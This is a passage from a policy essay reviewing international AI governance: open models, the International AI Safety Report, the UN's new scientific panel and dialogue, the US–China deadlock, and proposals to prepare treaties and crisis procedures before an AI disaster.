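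Tarkowski described most fears about AI risk as uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated. Later evidence counts against this judgement. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. But Tarkowski's warning about concentrated power does not depend on the risks being small, and it would have been stronger without that claim.

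Kathleen Siminyu, who builds speech technology for Kiswahili, is interested in smaller systems that communities make for themselves. She cites a 2023 test in which the model behind ChatGPT scored zero on a standard measure of Zulu translation. She also describes a project in which more than 350 volunteers helped search for drugs against leishmaniasis, a neglected disease of poor regions, and found several candidates worth further study.

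Siminyu is warier of openness than Tarkowski. She worries that a technology giant could take a community's language data and sell products based on it back to the same people, so she praises a licence that the Māori media organisation Te Hiku Media wrote to keep control of its recordings. Restricting use through a licence is a different remedy from publishing everything, but Tarkowski shares some of her concern and suggests letting owners withhold their data from training and perhaps charging AI companies a levy.

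Brandon Jackson, of the Public AI Network, wants the state to build AI. His "British AI Corporation" would copy the early BBC, which received a share of the price of every radio set sold and so had to make programmes that people wanted to hear. The new corporation would likewise earn its income from use. Jackson suggests about £250 million to start, which would pay 500 people £100,000 a year for five years but leave nothing for chips. The major laboratories spend more than £100 million a week, by the 2026 estimate, so his budget would be far too small for a frontier model, though it might pay for useful public services built on smaller models.

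Mira Lane and Stacey King, both of Google, worry about such national projects. They warn that rules rewarding domestic AI will heighten competition between countries and could weaken trust between business and government. They would start with existing laws and standards bodies, then add shared benchmarks and wider access to data and computing power. Google had a commercial interest in this approach. Google Search also funded the collection, but several contributors sharply criticize large technology companies, so the funding does not seem to have determined the collection's position.

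Micaela Mantegna, a lawyer who specialises in AI ethics, raises the prior question of whether a decision is suitable for automation at all. Her answer depends on how complex the decision is, how much harm it could do and how much explanation it needs. By these criteria, a film recommendation is easily suitable but a court verdict is not. She also borrows a 2016 rule of thumb, now long out of date, that AI suits tasks a person can do with less than a second of thought. Her point about verdicts still holds, because a defendant is owed reasons however capable the system is.

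### Scientists as go-betweens

The July 2024 comment from Chatham House, published a month after the essays, argued for bodies led by scientists. It said that governments cannot keep politics out of their negotiations even when they share a goal, and that political leaders are under pressure to sound certain. Scientists, in its view, work from evidence, can admit uncertainty and are used to having their work criticized. Western and Chinese researchers had met in Beijing that March to discuss "red lines" for AI. Experts from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, had contributed to the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report.

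The comment warns that politicians can co-opt supposedly independent experts, reframe their findings or blame them for unpopular decisions, and that some scientists have political biases. It adds that even an honest report matters only if its findings reach policymakers.

Two full editions of the report have appeared since, in January 2025 and February 2026, and the second supports the argument fairly well. Its advisory panel includes nominees from China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, whose governments disagree on most other issues. Bengio and colleagues limited political influence partly through the rules they worked under. Governments' nominees offered only technical comments, the writers had the final say, and the report recommends no policies.

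The drawback of those rules is that governments have less of a stake in the AI report than in the IPCC's reports. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to disown the result. Bengio's team also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid overlap with the UN's new scientific panel. The narrower scope may well be sensible, but choosing which risks to study is partly a political decision. Francine Bennett had objected to a similarly narrow focus before the Bletchley Park summit.

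Equitable Futures' newsletter post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* recounts that the United States backed the 2025 edition of the report but refused to back the next. The practical loss was limited, because researchers from Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. So scientific exchange continued despite the disagreement between governments, much as one would expect from the July 2024 comment. But the comment did not foresee that Washington would simply decline to endorse the scientists' report, rather than co-opt or blame them.

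Two weeks later, in its New Delhi comment, Chatham House repeated that scientist-led bodies can have a strong depoliticising effect. It also acknowledged the American refusal and called a global AI treaty "a distant dream". These positions are compatible, since scientists may keep talking to each other without bringing their governments any closer to a deal.

The October 2023 guess about Britain's institute was nearly right. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, runs the report's secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Something like an IPCC for AI therefore exists, and it has published more quickly than the IPCC did.

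### Does shared evidence lead states to act?

On the day the 2026 edition came out, Bengio said that "the ball is in policymakers' hands", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The case for scientific bodies depends on whether governments that accept the same evidence then tend to adopt similar rules. If they do, a good report is a step towards an inspectorate or a treaty; otherwise, it mainly informs its readers. The response so far has been limited. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that most such measures were still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to write them into law.

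The United States had refused to back the report, but in 2026 it asked AI companies to restrict some of their models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that US officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that the officials could assess what the model could do. They had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. This comes close to the illustrative testing rule, applied by one country to its own companies. Yet in September a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules, according to *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026).

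Evidence can evidently lead a government to act, at least when it concerns a particular model and the country's own security. It is much less clear that the evidence has to be shared or come from an international panel. American officials may have read the safety report, but they had their own reasons to worry and could do their own testing.

A fair test would start from a finding that is firm but burdensome to act on, such as evidence that a widely used safety test misses a dangerous capability. Researchers could record each country's testing rules before the report came out and check them again a year or two later. They would look at which governments had changed their rules, whether officials cited the report, and whether countries on the panel had changed their rules more than those outside it. The most convincing result would be for the US and Chinese governments each to impose the same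 burdensome requirement on their own developers after reading the same finding. If governments tighten their rules only after an incident at home, a better report will not change much. An inspectorate would not be an easy substitute either, because states would first have to agree to create it.

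## The United Nations, the US–China deadlock and preparing for a crisis

In August 2025, UN member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, neither of which can inspect anyone. Both began as recommendations from the UN advisory body. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body's 39 members came from 33 countries and worked for a year from October 2023.

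### From the advisory body to the new institutions

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, among them 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group.

The experts recommended a scientific panel with a yearly report, a policy dialogue twice a year and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They also wanted an exchange for technical standards, a framework for training data, and a network and a fund to help poorer countries get expertise and computing power. They did not propose an agency that could monitor states or enforce rules, but wrote that this might change if the risks became more acute. They cited the world wars, which had led to the modern international system, as a precedent. Their UN report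 came out 18 months before Chatham House devoted a paper to the same idea, that disasters lead to new institutions.

The same month, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which has governing AI as one of its five objectives. *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) collected the views of seven specialists. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa thought that reaching any agreement was perhaps a triumph, though negotiators had weakened the commitments on equity. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, thought the Compact attempted too much too quickly, and blamed its weak and vague text on a lack of collaboration between member states. He also saw China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, argue together for a more state-driven approach.

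The Compact kept the panel and the dialogue but left their design for later. Chatham House's analysis focuses on the two bodies that resulted.

### "Mostly powerless"

General Assembly resolution A/79/325 set up a panel of 40 experts, who report every year, and a dialogue where governments, companies and civil society groups meet once a year. The advisory body had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year. Chatham House's comment *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), published about three weeks after the resolution, called the new arrangements a symbolic triumph and the world's most inclusive approach to AI governance, but said they would probably be mostly powerless.

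Money was one reason. The United States was cutting its UN funding, which made it harder to launch a global AI fund for developing countries. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which serves both bodies, would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, some from technology companies. Critics could then question the panel's independence, even if no company asked for anything in return.

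The comment also predicted trouble from the rivalry between the United States and China. As the United States withdrew from multilateral organisations, China was gaining influence at the UN. It had worked with the G77 in the Compact negotiations to promote state control and non-interference, and in 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building. Finally, neither new body can force a state or company to do anything, and both may work too slowly to keep up with AI. The comment leaves open whether they could even warn of an approaching catastrophe.

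The resolution excludes military AI, so it is unclear how the UN will handle technology that has both civilian and military uses. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, is an example. In April 2026, the company gave selected organisations access to it so that they could repair their own systems. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic engineers have reportedly helped the US National Security Agency use the model against adversaries. A UN discussion that covers only the repairs would leave out much of the reason governments care about Mythos.

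The September comment recommends that the UN hold the dialogue alongside existing meetings, to avoid duplication and attract more participants, and help civil society groups take part without giving technology companies too much influence. It also recommends that countries active in several AI initiatives, such as Britain, keep those efforts consistent. This might produce new norms, which can influence behaviour without being binding. But better-organised meetings would do little about American funding, great-power rivalry or the lack of enforcement.

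### The first dialogue and the panel's first report

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, in the same week as two established UN technology meetings, much as the comment had advised. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the number of national delegations at 163, although Brookings described all 193 member states as sitting at the same table. More than 60 ministers came. The United States sent a working-level delegation, whose speaker, a White House science adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

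The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI holds promise if countries weigh its benefits against its risks; gaps in computing power and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. A government could agree with all four without changing any laws. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named red lines among his priorities, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, but the co-chairs' list does not include them.

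The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If most governments mainly want better access to AI, they have little reason to antagonise the companies that supply it, so an inclusive forum doesn't automatically produce pressure for stricter rules.

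Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the scientific panel's preliminary report. According to the report, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15 per cent. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

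The report also warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is awkward for any scientific body. In remarks published in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) the day before the meeting, Ressa called the UN the body that could deliver a multilateral solution and asked whether its member states would act.

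The September 2025 forecast was right about enforcement and partly right about rivalry. China wanted a larger role, but much of its competition with the United States moved outside the UN. Brookings reports that 29 countries signed an agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, while Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and rare earth supply chains, reached 24 signatories. Lack of money did not prevent the first report or the first meeting. The dialogue's future is less secure, because the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

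### Why governments are stuck

Three months before the Geneva meeting, Wilkinson and colleagues published a bleaker assessment in "Breaking the deadlock on AI governance". They argue that international efforts have failed because of politics and money, not because nobody foresaw the risks.

The United States has little reason to accept international limits because it hosts many of the leading AI companies and can regulate them itself. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each country also fears losing a race to build AI that would give its rival an unmatchable advantage. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI investment in 2025 and a figure of $110 billion for private AI investment in the United States. These figures are not strictly comparable, because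 the American one excludes public money, but together the two countries outspend the rest of the world.

Weak institutions make the deadlock worse. The UN generally cannot override its members, and because it seeks consensus, its agreements tend to contain only what every member will accept. Others had already criticised the Compact for this. The EU has a detailed AI law but few frontier companies, and many countries that might have copied the law have turned elsewhere.

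Governments also have far fewer AI resources than the companies they might regulate. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026, whereas the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million in 2025 on lobbying in Brussels alone. These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, since regulators can inspect data centres without building their own. But they need specialists, some computing power and the legal authority to examine models, and most are short of all three.

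Wilkinson and colleagues call their last barrier "knowledge collapse". Public trust in governments, media and scientists has fallen, companies control most of the testing, and countries increasingly disagree about basic facts. This is the least convincing of the four barriers, because scientists from rival states agreed on much in the International AI Safety Report.

### Lessons from three crises

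Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after a disaster, when inaction is worse than cooperation. They used published research and interviews to examine three earlier crises, and identified four factors that shape the response. People have to see the event as a shared threat, and someone needs enough recognised authority to act quickly. Institutions must have procedures they can use at once. Reforms last only if the main players' interests stay aligned after the emergency.

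Their main example of successful cooperation is the response to the 2007–08 financial crisis. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and banks in all the major economies were in trouble at the same time, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and could use extraordinary powers. Afterwards, the G20 became the main forum for global economic coordination, governments created the Financial Stability Board from a weaker predecessor, and regulators agreed the Basel III rules on bank capital. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

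WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files across Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. The National Cyber Security Centre was new but had the technical credibility to coordinate the response. An independent researcher stopped the attack's spread by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its handling of cyber crises. Much less changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

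The paper nonetheless credits WannaCry with helping to clarify which targets are off limits to states in cyberspace. However, one of its footnotes dates the relevant UN norms to as early as 2015, so diplomats had begun to agree on them two years before the attack. WannaCry may still have made the norms more persuasive.

COVID-19 was much more destructive, causing an estimated 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths, but it led to few lasting international arrangements. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, governments competed for vaccines, and disputes about the origin of the virus politicized expertise. Even the Pandemic Agreement that followed has no binding guidance on fair access to vaccines.

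Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to durable rules if the problem is undeniable and hurts all major powers about equally. It also helps if the field has respected experts and working institutions. Many plausible AI crises would not meet these conditions. If an American company's model caused serious damage in China, or the reverse, the harm would be unequal and the two governments would probably dispute the cause. Each could treat the accident as proof that the other was reckless, as happened with COVID-19. A market crash caused by trading systems might be more likely to lead to durable rules, because it could hurt both economies at once.

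### What to prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues want states to make as many decisions as possible before a crisis. Governments would draft treaties in advance, fixing the scope and main obligations but including interchangeable parts for different kinds of crisis. They would also agree on red lines that activate a set procedure when crossed. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, governments would already have a protocol for reporting the threat. Existing organisations could start without a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks that involve AI.

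Besides doing research, AI safety institutes would have formal roles in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Governments would define in advance when they could demand data or restrict a system, with judicial limits on those powers. Allied countries' institutes would form joint response teams, and leaders would have confidential channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Developers would build "kill switches" into their systems, and governments would encourage investment in chips that report where and how customers use them.

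Some of these tools are less useful than they sound. A kill switch can stop a model on a company's own servers, but not copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. According to an April expert comment from Chatham House (2026), AI has outgrown policies that focus on hardware. That is also a reason to expect less from tracking chips.

A more basic problem with the ready-made treaty is that Wilkinson and colleagues would let states begin drafting it while postponing difficult questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty, which are much of the reason for the deadlock. If the draft does not settle who may examine a Chinese model, negotiators will face the same dispute during an emergency, with less time to resolve it.

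The case for giving safety institutes a crisis role is stronger, because an institute that can examine a suspect model quickly is useful even if no international agreement follows. Preparation also matters because, as Wilkinson and colleagues concede, crises have not reliably produced good governance, and unprepared governments may have to accept rules that others wrote in a hurry. Wilkinson and colleagues call their whole approach "explicitly second-best".

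### Does agreement need a disaster?

The case studies cannot show that states need a crisis to reach agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises and examined what followed, so their method could not find agreements that states reached without one. They also derive four conditions for success from these three cases, only one of which led to a major international regime. The cases are reasonable evidence that preparation helps after a disaster, but much weaker evidence that nothing important will happen before one.

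The paper's own example of a ready-made treaty suggests that governments can reach agreement without a crisis. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigeration. The draft was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Political positions changed in the meantime, but the paper identifies no disaster that changed them. The early UN cyber norms also suggest that patient diplomacy can sometimes be enough.

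No substantial reply to the paper seems to have been published, but the AI model Mythos soon provided a partial test of it. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, recalls a national security contact joking that no one had cared about AI before the model appeared. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Mythos seems to have alarmed US officials into opening a dialogue with China on AI guardrails. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and government-to-government talks on AI were among the main results. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published a hopeful assessment that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

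So a warning was apparently enough to start a conversation, even without a catastrophe, but whether it can produce an agreement is much less certain. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will create "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

The alarm over Mythos also led to hasty policy. On 12 June, the Trump administration barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. The EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it. Chatham House's July comment argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes leaves everyone less ready for a shared crisis. This fits the paper's concession that a shock can produce bad rules as easily as good ones.

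The Beijing talks would disprove the strong version of the crisis argument if the two governments agreed on something specific before any major accident, such as a duty to notify each other when a developer loses control of a model. Failure alone would not prove that a disaster was necessary. Researchers would still need to compare many agreements on dangerous technologies, including those that no disaster preceded, and examine disasters that led to no agreement.

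### Can other countries go ahead without Washington and Beijing?

Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the United States and China must lay the foundation for global AI safety, though other countries will have to do some of the work, such as improving security at biological laboratories. Chatham House's comments are more divided. The July comment repeats the New Delhi comment's view that global governance cannot work without the United States, but recommends that other countries bypass Washington through regional and middle-power cooperation.

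Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), published a month after the Geneva meeting, supports a proposal from the meeting for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives and let smaller coalitions move first. Some countries would pool computing power, while others would work with companies and researchers on common standards, such as those for detecting deepfakes. Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, and the comment recommends starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports.

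The comment compares the proposal partly to the aviation agency ICAO. The comparison is generous, because ICAO checks how governments enforce their rules and the UN would have no such power here. The comment is more realistic in acknowledging that the plan could not bind the United States or China. Still, a small developer could avoid paying to certify the same product several times, and regulators could learn from accidents in other countries. These benefits would be real, but they would not stop an American or Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model.

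The EU may be able to do more. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI, although Wilkinson and colleagues consider the code vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Its influence will be properly tested when a European safety requirement conflicts with the release plans of a leading American or Chinese developer. If the company makes the model safer everywhere, other countries will have influenced frontier AI without a US–China agreement. If the company keeps the model out of Europe, or American pressure persuades the EU to drop the requirement, Singer's view will look much stronger.
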